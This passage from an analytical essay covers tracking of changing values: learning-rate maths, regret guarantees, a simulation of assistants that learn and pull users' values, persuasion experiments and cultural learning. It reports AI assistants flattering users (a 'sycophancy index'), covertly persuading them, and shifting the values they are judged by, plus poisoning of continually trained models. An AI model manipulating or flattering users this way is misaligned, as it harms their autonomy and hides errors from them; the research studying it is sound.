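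| Gain from tracking | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The average gain from tracking is smaller under shocks than under drift, and much less evenly spread. In the 36 per cent of fifty-year periods without a jump, a town that tracks pays for surveys throughout and gains nothing. Under drift, a town that never adjusts has lost a quarter of its utility on average after ten years, so the benefits of tracking show much sooner.

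This makes tracking hard to sustain when change comes in shocks. A town that judges tracking by its recent results is most likely to abandon it during a long calm, even though the chance of a jump in the next year is still 2 per cent.

The comparison changes if watching the optimum takes little effort and each adjustment takes a lot. If the council that rewrites its water law only when the gap reaches half a unit sees the optimum clearly, its mean squared lag under drift is about 0.05, lower than the 0.085 of a tracker that closes a tenth of the gap every year. Under shocks the council has no lag, because every jump is large enough to trigger a new law. Institutional friction does less harm here than slow yearly adjustment, because the council closes the whole gap whenever it acts.

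### Trends

A trend adds a lag that always points the same way. If the optimum moves by v each year, the lag settles where the yearly correction equals the yearly movement:

lag = (1 − w) × v / w

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the tracker stays 0.09 behind. Doubling the speed doubles the lag. The learning rate matters more here than it does for a random walk. Halving w to 0.05 roughly doubles the lag behind the trend, to 0.19, but raises the typical lag behind process A only by about half, from 0.29 to 0.43. Tomašev and colleagues replace their random walk with constant velocity to solve their model by hand, and this also changes how much a lower learning rate increases the lag.

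A tracker can remove this lag by estimating the optimum's speed as well as its position. Each year it moves by its estimated speed. It then measures its gap from the optimum, closes a fraction w of that gap, and adds a smaller fraction g of the gap to its speed estimate. As long as the tracker falls short, the estimated speed keeps rising, so the gap can settle only at zero.

After a jump, though, such a tracker's estimate of the trend includes part of the jump. With w = 0.1 and g = 0.01, it reaches the new optimum after about twelve years and is 0.28 past it more than twenty years after the jump. On A and B without a trend, its mean squared lag is still about 0.085, since the overshoot cancels the benefit of catching up sooner. With a trend of 0.01 a year, it avoids a steady lag of 0.09, which is a modest gain next to the typical random lag of 0.29. The gain would be much larger for a faster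 trend.

In the town, a council that had followed thirty years of steady drying could make this mistake after a single dramatic drought. It would keep tightening the rules for years after the optimum had stopped moving.

### Guarantees for any path

The results so far are averages over two random processes. Computer scientists and statisticians also look for guarantees that hold for every path the optimum could take. They measure a tracker by its *regret*, its total loss beyond that of a tracker that is always at the optimum. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the average excess loss per step shrinks towards zero.

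No tracker can guarantee this if the optimum may move without limit, so each guarantee assumes some limit on the movement. One option is to limit the number of abrupt changes. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2020), in *Recursive Experts*, start from a learner whose regret on a fixed target grows as T^(1−α), where α is at most ½. If the target changes C times and the learner restarts at each change, it faces about C fixed targets in a row, each lasting about T/C steps. The total regret is therefore of order

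C × (T/C)^(1−α) = C^α × T^(1−α)

With α = ½ this is √(CT), so quadrupling the number of changes doubles the regret. The calculation assumes that the learner knows when to restart, but Gokcesu and Gokcesu achieve the same order of regret without that knowledge.

Squared error allows a much better guarantee. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, study a target that stays constant except for S jumps, which a tracker observes with noise of variance σ². If the range of the jumps is bounded, their algorithm has a regret of at most order

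σ² × (S + 1) × log T + S

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order σ² × (S + 1) × log(T/(S + 1)), which is nearly the same. Each jump therefore adds unavoidable error, which grows only slowly with the length of the record. It is not yet known whether an algorithm can close the small remaining gap without knowing T and S in advance.

When a target jumps more than once, missing one jump can cause a learner to miss the next, a problem Gafni and colleagues had to solve. Suppose a town's optimum is at 0 for twenty years, at 1 for the next twenty, and then returns to 0. If the council misses the first jump, it compares new surveys with the average over all forty years, which is 0.5. The return to 0 then looks like a change of half a unit instead of a full unit, and the council needs about four times as much evidence to detect it.

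Earlier methods usually avoided this problem by assuming that jumps are large or far apart. The new algorithm makes no such assumption. For every date since its last restart, it compares the average before that date with the average after it, and it restarts when the largest difference, adjusted for noise, passes a slowly rising threshold. It is designed to ignore small or brief changes, because responding to them would do more harm than missing them. Gafni and colleagues prove that these missed changes do limited damage to later detection, since a large and lasting change would have triggered a restart.

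They also tested the algorithm on records of processor use at Amazon Web Services, where software upgrades can change demand abruptly. It had a lower total squared error than either a moving average or a tracker that gradually discounts old data, even though the researchers had tuned both on the data beforehand.

### A budget for movement

Another way to limit the optimum's movement is to cap the total distance it travels, whether in many small steps or a few large ones. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced a similar budget, V, for the total change in the costs a decision-maker faces. When costs curve upwards around the optimum, as squared distance does, and the decision-maker gets noisy measurements of their slope, the lowest regret anyone can guarantee over T rounds is of order √(VT). The average regret per round shrinks to zero if V grows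 more slowly than T, but not if V grows in proportion to T.

Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, found a better guarantee for squared error. Their budget, C, is the *total variation*, the sum of the sizes of all the optimum's steps. The best possible regret, apart from logarithmic factors, is of order

T^(1/3) × C^(2/3) × σ^(4/3) + C² + σ²

The term C² remains even with perfect observations, because a forecaster cannot foresee a jump and a single jump could use the whole budget.

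For trackers that give fixed weights to past observations, the first term becomes T^(1/2) × C × σ. With C and σ both equal to 1, this term is 1,000 after a million steps, compared with 100 for the best possible tracker. If the optimum must spread its movement evenly, with no step longer than 1/T, a well-tuned tracker with fixed weights matches the best possible tracker up to constant factors. Fixed weights therefore do much worse only when the optimum can concentrate its movement in jumps.

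Baby and Wang's method averages all observations since its last restart and restarts when it detects too much movement. The average therefore covers many years during calm periods and only a few after a jump. The method does not require the budget in advance.

By this measure, process A travels about 0.11 units a year and process B only 0.02, or 5.6 units and 1 unit over fifty years. A limit on total movement therefore allows shocks to have a higher variance than drift. The two processes can still tie in mean squared lag because that depends on variance, which sums the squares of the steps, while total variation sums their sizes.

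Both processes also keep changing at a constant average rate, so the total change in each grows in proportion to time. No tracker with noisy observations can reduce its average loss to zero on either of them. Guarantees of vanishing regret apply only to societies whose values change less and less each year, or to a finite stretch of history with limited change.

### Trackers that do not know the process

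A real council knows neither the variance of the optimum's steps nor the size of its own errors. Both make survey results vary, but they call for opposite responses. Piray and Daw point out that the two can be distinguished by comparing successive observations. Movements of the optimum persist, so they make neighbouring surveys resemble each other. Errors are independent from one survey to the next, so they weaken the resemblance.

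This would be difficult with the town's data. With q = 0.02 and r = 0.5, the difference between two successive surveys has a variance of q + 2r = 1.02, of which the optimum's movement accounts for only 0.02. A council that mistook a little of the noise for movement would learn much too fast.

Even perfect estimates of q and r would not show whether the optimum drifts or jumps, because A and B have the same variances and the same correlations between years. The council could use the estimates to set its rate at 0.18, but not to decide whether to change that rate after a surprise.

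*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) contrasts the Kalman filter with change-point models, in which a surprise raises the learning rate. A customer who has tried a bakery's croissants many times should hardly change their opinion after a bad one. But if the bakery has just hired a new pastry chef, past croissants are a poor guide, and the next few should count for much more.

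A tracker can calculate such a changing rate exactly from the probabilities that the last jump happened one step ago, two steps ago and so on, but the number of possibilities grows with each observation. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) replaces them with a few simple trackers that run side by side, each with its own fixed rate. The final estimate is a weighted average of their estimates, and a tracker gains weight when it predicts the latest observations well.

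Their example is a share whose price fluctuates around $10 with a variance of 1 until its average suddenly jumps to $20. Five days after the jump, a tracker with a rate of 0.2 is still $3.28 short on average, while one with a rate of 0.8 is within a cent. In calm periods, however, noise gives the fast tracker a mean squared error of 0.67, six times that of the slow one. A mixture can give more weight to the slow tracker in calm periods and to the fast one after the jump.

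*Correction* (Wilson, Nassar and colleagues, 2018) fixed an error in the original calculations and again found that a second learning rate improves performance substantially, while a third adds little. This result is for a target that stays still between jumps, so it does not show how many rates a society with both drift and shocks would need.

The mixture needs an assumption about how often jumps occur. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe the same difficulty in an older method called Fixed Share. This method combines several predictors and assumes a constant chance of switching from one to another. If the user sets that chance wrongly, the extra loss grows in proportion to time. Koolen and de Rooij discuss versions that learn the switching rate from the data, or that start with frequent switching and reduce it. One version suits changes that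 come in clusters. Another orders the predictors and makes switches between neighbours more likely, which suits a target that drifts.

A tracker can avoid committing to one length of history by combining learners that restarted at different times. Running a new learner from every past date would take a lot of computation, but Gokcesu and Gokcesu show that a suitable selection of learners can achieve the best possible order of regret. The extra computation grows only with the logarithm of the length of the record, so a thousand times as much history requires only about ten more layers of learners.

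## Simulated societies with AI assistants that learn their users' values

In the calculations so far, the optimum moves independently of the system that tracks it. A personal AI assistant tracks its user's values but also partly shapes them, because the user listens to it. Tomašev and colleagues built their 2026 model to study this loop. Their main worry is *value lock-in*, in which people keep values that no longer suit their circumstances because their assistants repeatedly draw them back to what they used to think.

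### Two trackers that follow each other

Each simulated user has values V, and each user's assistant has a model of those values, M. At every step the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its model and the user:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

M is therefore a running average of the user's past values, with the most weight on recent ones. The user changes for four reasons at once:

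V(t+1) = V(t) + w × (E − V) + α × (M − V) + pull of neighbours + random exploration

The term with w represents learning from experience, which moves the user towards the optimum. The term with α moves the user towards the assistant's estimate of their values. In the town with the reservoir, a resident who has begun to doubt the point of a green lawn might ask an assistant for gardening advice and get suggestions for better sprinklers, because the assistant has learned from years of conversations about lawns.

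Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they concede that this usage is not standard and that α can be read as a kind of influence. In the model, α does not affect how faithfully an assistant carries out requests. Tomašev and colleagues assume that an assistant that fits its user closely is trusted more and so has more influence. This is a large assumption, since an assistant could know a user's values very well and hardly affect them. "Pull" is a clearer name for α because the results are about influence.

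Users hand over tasks with probability exp(−γ × distance²), where the distance is between V and M and γ is normally 5. The assistant then acts on M, so the user's utility depends on how well M suits present conditions. Users judge the assistant only by whether it agrees with them, so they keep giving tasks to an assistant that is out of date in the same way they are. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

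### What the simulations found

The simulations normally have 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, in a random network where each user has between 1 and 20 neighbours. By default, α and λ are 0.1, and w and the pull of neighbours are 0.05. A step has no fixed length in real time, so the ratios between these rates matter more than their sizes. At the defaults, the assistant's pull is twice as strong as that of experience.

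In the paper's simulations of constant environmental drift, a stronger pull left users further from the optimum and with lower utility. After a shock of 0.8, populations with a stronger pull took longer to regain 90 per cent of their earlier utility. Recovery times rose most sharply when the assistant was persuasive but had an outdated picture of its user (α above 0.25 and λ below 0.1).

A smaller experiment applied a shock of 1.5 at step 30 and stopped at step 150. With α at 0.1, users fell far behind and then recovered quickly. With α at 0.5, they were still far from the optimum and using their assistants heavily at the end.

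### The lag behind a trend

A short calculation explains the cost of the pull when the optimum moves at a constant speed v. Once the system has settled, the user and the assistant both move at speed v as well. The assistant moves by λ times its distance from the user, so it must trail the user by v/λ. It then drags the user back by α × v/λ at every step. The user's learning has to make up for this drag and still supply the speed v:

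w × lag = v + α × v/λ

lag = (α + λ) × v / (λ × w)

At the default settings, the user's lag is 40v, compared with 20v for a user whose assistant has no pull. The assistant is 50v behind. The amount the pull adds to the user's lag depends only on the ratio of α to λ, so an assistant that learns five times as fast as it pulls would raise the lag from 20v to only 24v.

The distance between user and assistant, v/λ, does not depend on α. A user with a very influential assistant lags much further behind the trend but finds the assistant just as agreeable, so usage does not fall. Tomašev and colleagues prove from these equations that, when the trend is steady and α is constant, any increase in α raises total error.

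If everyone has the same optimum, neighbours don't change the average lag, because what one person gains from a connection another loses. The figures for a single pair therefore also describe the average of a whole population.

### Under a random walk the pull costs less

The proof assumes a trend, but the paper defines smooth drift as a random walk. This matters because a random walk often doubles back, and a user who has fallen behind is sometimes saved the trip. For a random walk with a variance of q per step, the same equations give

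mean squared lag = q × ((α + λ)² + λw) / (2λw × (α + λ + w))

This rises from 10q without any pull to 18q at the defaults, a factor of 1.8. Under a trend, the squared lag rises fourfold. The table compares three levels of pull, with λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05. Unless stated otherwise, its figures and the other worked figures for this model below come from the equations for one pair without exploration.

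| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag behind a trend | 20v | 40v | 120v |
| Mean squared lag behind a random walk | 10q | 18q | 56q |
| Slowest recovery constant after a shock | 20 steps | 46 steps | 128 steps |
| Time to regain 90% of full utility after a shock of 0.8 | 25 steps | 50 steps | about 150 steps |

The second row also holds for repeated shocks with the same variance per step, because the user and the assistant both give fixed weights to the past.

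At the default step length of 0.002, the random walk reduces utility by almost nothing at any of these levels. The typical lag at α = 0.1 is below 0.01, which reduces utility by less than 0.02 per cent. A trend at the same speed would reduce it by 1.3 per cent at α = 0.1 and 11 per cent at α = 0.5.

The proof leaves out exploration, and adding it reverses the result, so that a moderate pull helps the user. By default, exploration nudges each of a user's 60 values at random by about 0.001 per step, and together these nudges have 15 times the variance of the optimum's own movement. The assistant's running average steadies the user against them. With both sources of movement included, the mean squared lag of a user without neighbours falls from 0.00064 with no pull to 0.00043 at α = 0.1, though both figures are tiny. In the paper's appendix, simulations with high exploration and a weak pull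 also end with low utility, because the pull does too little to steady users against the nudges.

A random walk with the default settings therefore can't easily explain the fall in utility that Tomašev and colleagues report under drift. Drift in a steady direction, or with much longer steps, would produce it. The case against a strong pull is good for societies whose values follow a trend, but much weaker for those whose values change in random directions.

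### The trap after a shock is a slow recovery

After a single shock, the distance from the optimum shrinks as a sum of two exponentials. Their rates are the solutions for s of

s² + (α + λ + w) × s + λw = 0

All the coefficients are positive, so both solutions have negative real parts and every displacement dies away. Tomašev and colleagues prove this for any undirected network and any positive rates. The slower of the two exponentials determines how long recovery takes. It shrinks to 37 per cent of its initial size (one time constant) in about 46 steps at the defaults and 128 at α = 0.5.

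This means that, in the experiment with the shock of 1.5, the population with the strong pull was recovering slowly, not persistently trapped as the paper describes. The experiment ran for only 120 steps after the shock, less than one time constant for that population. At that point its users should still be 0.55 from the optimum, with about 55 per cent of full utility. They would regain 90 per cent about 230 steps after the shock, long after the chart ends.

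In another experiment, at α = 0.4, recovery times levelled off as shocks got larger, which the paper interprets as a plateau of maladaptation. But exponential recovery implies such a curve, because doubling a large shock adds about 75 steps to the recovery, whether the shock grows from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4.

A slow recovery can still do lasting damage, because if shocks arrive every hundred steps on average and recovery takes 150, users will spend most of their lives behind. The trust trap makes this harder to notice. In the equations, usage after the shock of 1.5 dips to about 72 per cent with the weak pull, because users move away from their assistants as they adapt, but never drops below 94 per cent with the strong pull. Flattery would hide the problem further. Tomašev and colleagues add a *sycophancy index* that shrinks the disagreement a user perceives, and at an index of 0.9 even users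 with the weak pull would keep usage near 97 per cent.

In the basic model, the pull does not depend on how much a user uses the assistant, so someone who has stopped delegating anything to it is drawn back as strongly as before. If less use meant less influence, users who noticed that their assistant was out of date would recover faster than the model predicts.

### Pulls that do not fade

An assistant that follows only its user can delay a change in values but cannot stop it, because it eventually learns the user's new values. In some of the paper's extensions, the assistant can have more permanent effects.

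One of them adds values chosen by the developer. The assistant's model is then a compromise between the user's values and the developer's, which stay fixed at a point C. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other, their optima are at +1 and −1, and C is at 0. If the assistant's model gives equal weight to the developer's values and the user's, the groups settle permanently at +0.5 and −0.5 at the default rates.

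Neighbours can have a similar effect without AI. At the default rates, two connected people with optima at +1 and −1 settle at +1/3 and −1/3, even though their personal assistants have fully caught up with them and exert no pull. Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme case of this convergence *normative mode collapse*, in which everyone ends up at an average that may suit nobody.

In the most worrying extension, people learn about the world through their assistants, so a share φ of what they take for present conditions is the assistant's model of their own past values. This both strengthens the pull and weakens learning. When φ is one half, the lag behind a trend rises from 40v to 90v, and it grows without limit as φ approaches 1. A resident who hears about the reservoir only from an assistant that filters the news to suit someone who loves lawns has little chance to adapt.

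### When institutions follow people

In the extension where institutions follow people's average values at a rate κ and outside forces push the optimum at speed v, the optimum settles at a speed of

v / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ))

With κ at 0.05, this is v/2 without pull and v/3 at the default pull. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation* because the assistants hold back the users, who in turn hold back their institutions.

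By the model's measure of welfare, however, people are better off. Their lag at the default pull is 13v, compared with 40v when the optimum does not respond to them, because institutions now adapt to their pace. Calling this stagnation assumes that the outside push was worth following, which is plausible for some values. For others, a society that adapts its institutions to its people is better described as responsive.

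The town's council can change a water tariff to match what residents will accept, which moves the part of the optimum that depends on rules. But it cannot delay changes in the reservoir. A more realistic model would therefore let institutions move only some of the 60 dimensions.

### Should people follow the optimum?

The pull counts as harmful only on the assumption that moving towards the optimum is always good for people. Tomašev and colleagues concede that some shifts are harmful, and a stronger pull towards older values may then protect people. The equations would be the same in either case. The same α that keeps a society from adapting to a drought would also keep it from adapting to a dictatorship, and utility would fall in the model both times.

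The simulations also have a fixed population, with no births or deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues consider the model reasonable only within a generation. In the opinion surveys, much lasting change came from cohort replacement, as younger generations took the place of older ones. An assistant that has learned one person's history does not influence that person's grandchildren, though a developer's fixed values or a filter on information would affect every generation.

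### Adaptive alignment

The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose is *adaptive alignment*, which weakens the pull when users are far from the optimum:

rate of change of α = r × (α₀ − α) − η × α × (distance from V to E)²

Here α₀ is the normal level of pull, r is how quickly α returns to it, and η is how strongly distance reduces α. After a shock the distance is large and α drops, so the user can move freely. As the user catches up, α returns to normal.

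In their simulation, weakening the pull released users whom a constant α of 0.8 held back for the whole run. But if λ stayed low, the assistant's model remained near the old optimum and dragged users part of the way back when α recovered. The better version also raised λ in proportion to the squared distance, so the assistant learned fast while its user was changing fast.

Both rules need the distance from V to E, which nobody observes directly. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as an abstraction that developers would have to replace with indirect signals. An assistant that could measure the distance would know the optimum and could just tell the user that conditions had changed.

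The obvious substitute is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's model of them, which the assistant can estimate from recent conversations. This signal is most needed when the pull α is strong, but it is weakest then because a strong pull keeps the two close together. After the shock of 1.5, the distance peaks at 0.26 with α at 0.1 but at only 0.11 with α at 0.5.

Adaptive alignment would also remove the protection against harmful shifts. The assistant would treat a wave of propaganda that made intolerance advantageous like any other shock, and would stop holding its user to older values just when they might have been worth keeping. Faster learning would also make the assistant pick up more of the noise in what users say.

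### Change or noise in moral judgements

That noise is large even over two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

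The researchers also fitted a model of each person's choices in each session, to see whether people had changed how much weight they gave to factors such as the number of dependent children or years on the waiting list. The 147 steadiest people had stable answers and stable models, and over time they relied more on the factor they considered most important. Another 153 were unstable in both respects. For them, a model trained on one session generally made more errors as time passed, and models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group.

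An assistant should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from boredom. Keswani and colleagues could not reliably tell these apart. People who began to use fewer factors may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired after 200 comparisons. Choices alone don't show the reason, so the researchers recommend asking people to explain their judgements. In the simulation's terms, the right λ depends on why V is moving, which can't be determined from a record of V alone.

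Two weeks is too short to observe much real change in moral values, and the participants were lay people judging invented cases. The study is good evidence that a fast-learning assistant would pick up a lot of noise, but it doesn't show much about how quickly deeper values change.

### How strong is the pull in practice?

Nobody has measured α. The closest experiments test whether a chatbot can move people towards a position the researchers chose, whereas the simulated assistants pull users towards values the users held earlier.

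Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

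Some of this could be regression to the mean, since extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, and the neutral conversations concerned acts with average ratings near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out. The sample was still small and young, and each person discussed an act in a laboratory just after rating it.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

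The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned it. A personal assistant that has learned its user's outlook would not need a particular topic to come up, because that outlook could influence its advice on any subject. But it would also have less to argue about, since it mostly agrees with its user.

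If the chatbot's position was about one standard deviation from the typical user's, an effect of 0.034 in eight weeks closed roughly 0.4 per cent of the gap per week. The lag depends on how α compares with λ, and the time to recover also depends on w. Even a pull this small could outweigh experience if people's values take decades to adapt to new conditions. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week, which is some evidence against a slow accumulation.

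*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, looked for cases in which users had lost touch with their own judgement. It found distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no case of distorted value judgements. However, a gradual pull towards one's past opinions would be very hard to spot in a single conversation.

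### AI that changes the values it tracks

An assistant can also affect its own target in ways other than a slow drag. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) calls the general problem *performative target shift*, in which an AI system's actions influence the values by which people will later judge it. For example, if living with AI agents makes people more willing to let them act unsupervised, behaviour that once counted as a failure becomes acceptable.

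The assistants in the 2026 model do this by accident, because their only goal is to match their users. A system trained to maximise satisfaction could have a reason to do it, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Micah Carroll and colleagues made this precise in 2024 by treating a person's preferences as part of the situation that the system's actions can change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain that in this framework each existing training method favours the preferences a person holds at a different time. Imitating demonstrations favours early preferences, and training on people's ratings favours the views they hold after using the system.

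One cautious rule allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In practice, this rule may allow little besides doing nothing.

Kanwal and Tran think AI cannot avoid influencing people's preferences, so they propose limits on how it may change them. One limit is that people should still endorse the course of events when they look back at the end. On its own, this limit would be easy to satisfy by manipulation, since a person whose values have changed may well approve of the change. They therefore combine it with other limits, including one against manipulation. But an AI system has to infer preferences from behaviour and language, so it would be enforcing all of these limits on something it cannot observe directly.

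The most literal form of lock-in comes from a different model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, imagine many people who each try to estimate the same unknown quantity. A shared AI system averages their beliefs and reports the result, and everyone treats the report as independent evidence. People thus count their own opinions twice, and the AI system then learns from the inflated confidence. The group settles on a false belief with certainty if

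number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 people, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to lock the group in. Below that threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. Unlike the 2026 model, this one has a real tipping point and an outcome that later evidence cannot reverse, because people grow so sure of themselves that new observations stop affecting their beliefs. Simulated users in the 2026 model always respond to new conditions at the same rate. However, the unknown quantity in this model never changes, so the model does not show how a locked-in group would respond to drift or shocks.

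Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models from about a year of use. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in diversity turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, though, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and are not certain what caused the downturns. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also only a rough guide to their values.

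### How deployed models are updated

Real assistants are updated less often than the simulated ones. M changes a little at every step, but developers usually train a language model on judgements collected at one time and then release it. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a static snapshot of preferences, which does not update by itself while people use the model. The conversations that Qiu and colleagues studied came from three successive dated versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The underlying model's values thus stay fixed for months and then change abruptly, even if people's values drift smoothly.

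If developers release a new snapshot once a year, based on judgements that are already six months old, the model is between six and eighteen months behind, and a year behind on average. That delay is short when moral opinion changes slowly, over the decades in which generations replace one another. After a sudden shock, the model could give outdated advice for a year.

Personalisation works faster, because an assistant with a memory can revise its picture of a user after every conversation, as M does, while the underlying model stays the same. A real assistant therefore combines a fast tracker for each user with a slow one shared by all users. Until the next release, the shared tracker acts like the developer's fixed point C.

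Developers could update the underlying model continuously, but Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, warn that continual training can gradually overwrite behaviour from earlier training, and that hostile users may deliberately feed a model misleading examples. Existing safeguards limit the size of each update or mix old examples with new ones. According to Cai and colleagues, most protect a model's general abilities without giving special protection to the knowledge that matters for safety.

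Written principles may stay useful longer than a record of people's judgements at one time. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contrasts fixed rules, which are predictable but can fail in unforeseen situations, with judgement that can adapt. Tomašev and colleagues think an approach favouring judgement should in principle cope better with changing circumstances. Their model cannot test this, because its assistants have no principles or reasons and only average their users' past values.

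## How people, animals and cultures cope with changing environments

In the basic form of the 2026 model, people and assistants learn at constant rates, however surprising the world becomes. In laboratory experiments, psychologists have found that real people learn faster when they think something has changed.

### Learning after a surprise

In 2010 Matthew Nassar and colleagues asked people to predict the next number in a series. The numbers scattered around a hidden average, which stayed put for a while and then jumped without warning. A person's learning rate on each trial was the change in their prediction divided by their last error. A nearly ideal learner in this task uses

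learning rate = (1 + c × n) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of observations since the last jump, and c is the probability that the newest observation follows another jump. After nine observations, the rate should be 0.1 if the newest number is unremarkable, 1 if it clearly follows a jump, and 0.55 if a jump is as likely as not.

People roughly followed this pattern. They learned more from large errors and less from any error that came after a long steady run. But they differed widely in how strongly they reacted.

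In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues compared how people learn in stable and volatile periods. Participants chose repeatedly between a blue and a green option. Blue was the better choice throughout the stable phase, while in the volatile phase the better colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. People learned faster in the volatile phase. But an average over a whole phase cannot show whether their learning sped up after each switch or stayed at one higher rate throughout.

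Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) tested the same people on both jumps and drift. In one condition a hidden target sometimes jumped, so a surprising observation usually meant that it had moved. In the other the target wandered in small steps, and a surprising observation was a fluke. People correctly learned more from surprises in the first condition and less in the second. This is good evidence that people can adapt to the kind of change as well as the amount. But the researchers had explained both conditions beforehand, whereas outside the experiment people have to judge for themselves whether one dry summer is a fluke or the start of a new climate.

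### Copying and finding out

Learning for oneself takes effort, so people and animals often copy others instead. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers proposed a simple model of this choice. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, use a version in which each person makes one lifelong choice between two actions. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. Each generation has a probability Δ of a shock, after which the two actions are equally likely to be right. Non-traditionalists lose κ by finding out which action is right, while traditionalists avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation.

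Copying pays well while it is rare, because most of the people available to copy have checked the facts. As it spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose behaviour may date from before the last shock. Both types earn the same when the share of traditionalists is

x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ × (1 − Δ))

If Δ is κ/β or more, nobody copies. After a change, non-traditionalists switch at once, and traditionalists follow as more of the people they copy switch. The society therefore closes a fraction 1 − x of the gap each generation, as a simple tracker with that learning rate would. The table assumes that finding out the right action takes away half the benefit of acting on it.

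| Chance of a shock per generation | Traditionalists | Share of the gap closed per generation | Generations until 90% have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 11% | 20 |
| 25% | 67% | 33% | 6 |
| 40% | 33% | 67% | 3 |
| 50% or more | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The standard result is that copying works better when the environment changes slowly, and individual learning works better when it changes quickly. But copying does not make the society better off, because at equilibrium everyone's average payoff is β − κ, the same as if nobody copied. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, explain that researchers call this "Rogers' paradox", although it contradicts only their intuitions.

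Deffner and McElreath added people of different ages to the model and found that the paradox remained. But copying could raise a population's level of adaptation if the right behaviour helped people survive, because old people were then more likely to have it. In one comparison, 98 per cent of the population became social learners when the right behaviour improved survival, and 38 per cent did when it only increased fertility. The population with more copiers took longer to recover from a shock but ended up better adapted. This effect is probably weak for most values, since a mistaken attitude to lawns, for example, is much less likely to kill someone than a mistaken belief about poisonous plants.

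### Why the kind of change matters

In Rogers's model, a shock makes everything people learned before it worthless on average. Small steps would leave old knowledge nearly right. In the toy processes, this difference can change which strategy is better, even when the total amount of change is the same.

If a young person in the town copies the values that were exactly right twenty years ago, the expected squared error is 0.4 under both process A and process B. On the utility curve with β = 2, however, the copier gets an average of 62 per cent of full utility under drift and 73 per cent under shocks, because no jump occurs in two-thirds of twenty-year periods. If finding the present optimum used up 30 per cent of full utility, learning for oneself would be better under drift, but copying would be better under shocks.

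*The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (Turner, Moya and colleagues, 2023) notes that most models give the environment a fixed chance of changing before each generation, while some use regular cycles. In some models, a change makes all existing behaviour useless. In others, the environment returns to earlier states, so old behaviour becomes useful again.

Turner and colleagues also object that many models let individual learners always find the right answer in exchange for a penalty. In their own simulations, everyone learns by trial and error, and social learners simply start with information from a successful member of the previous generation. The researchers varied how often the best option changed, how many options there were, how much better the best one was, and how many chances people had to learn in a lifetime. Frequent change reduced social learning, as in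 the standard result. Having many options increased it, even when the environment changed often, because searching from scratch took longer and people could correct outdated information through experience.

This matters for values because people can live in far more than two ways. Someone raised with slightly outdated values may still have a better starting point than someone who has to try every alternative.

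Copying also survives better if change affects only part of what people know. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, 2016) describes a simulation in which each change gave a new payoff to only one of ten options. Social learning generally came to dominate, especially when the payoffs were unstable. The simulation also favoured copying in other ways, because copying carried no penalty and was always accurate, and some options could kill anyone who tried them. *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists* (Kandler and Laland, 2013) likewise found that a large part of the population used social learning even in highly unstable environments.

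### Remembering what used to work

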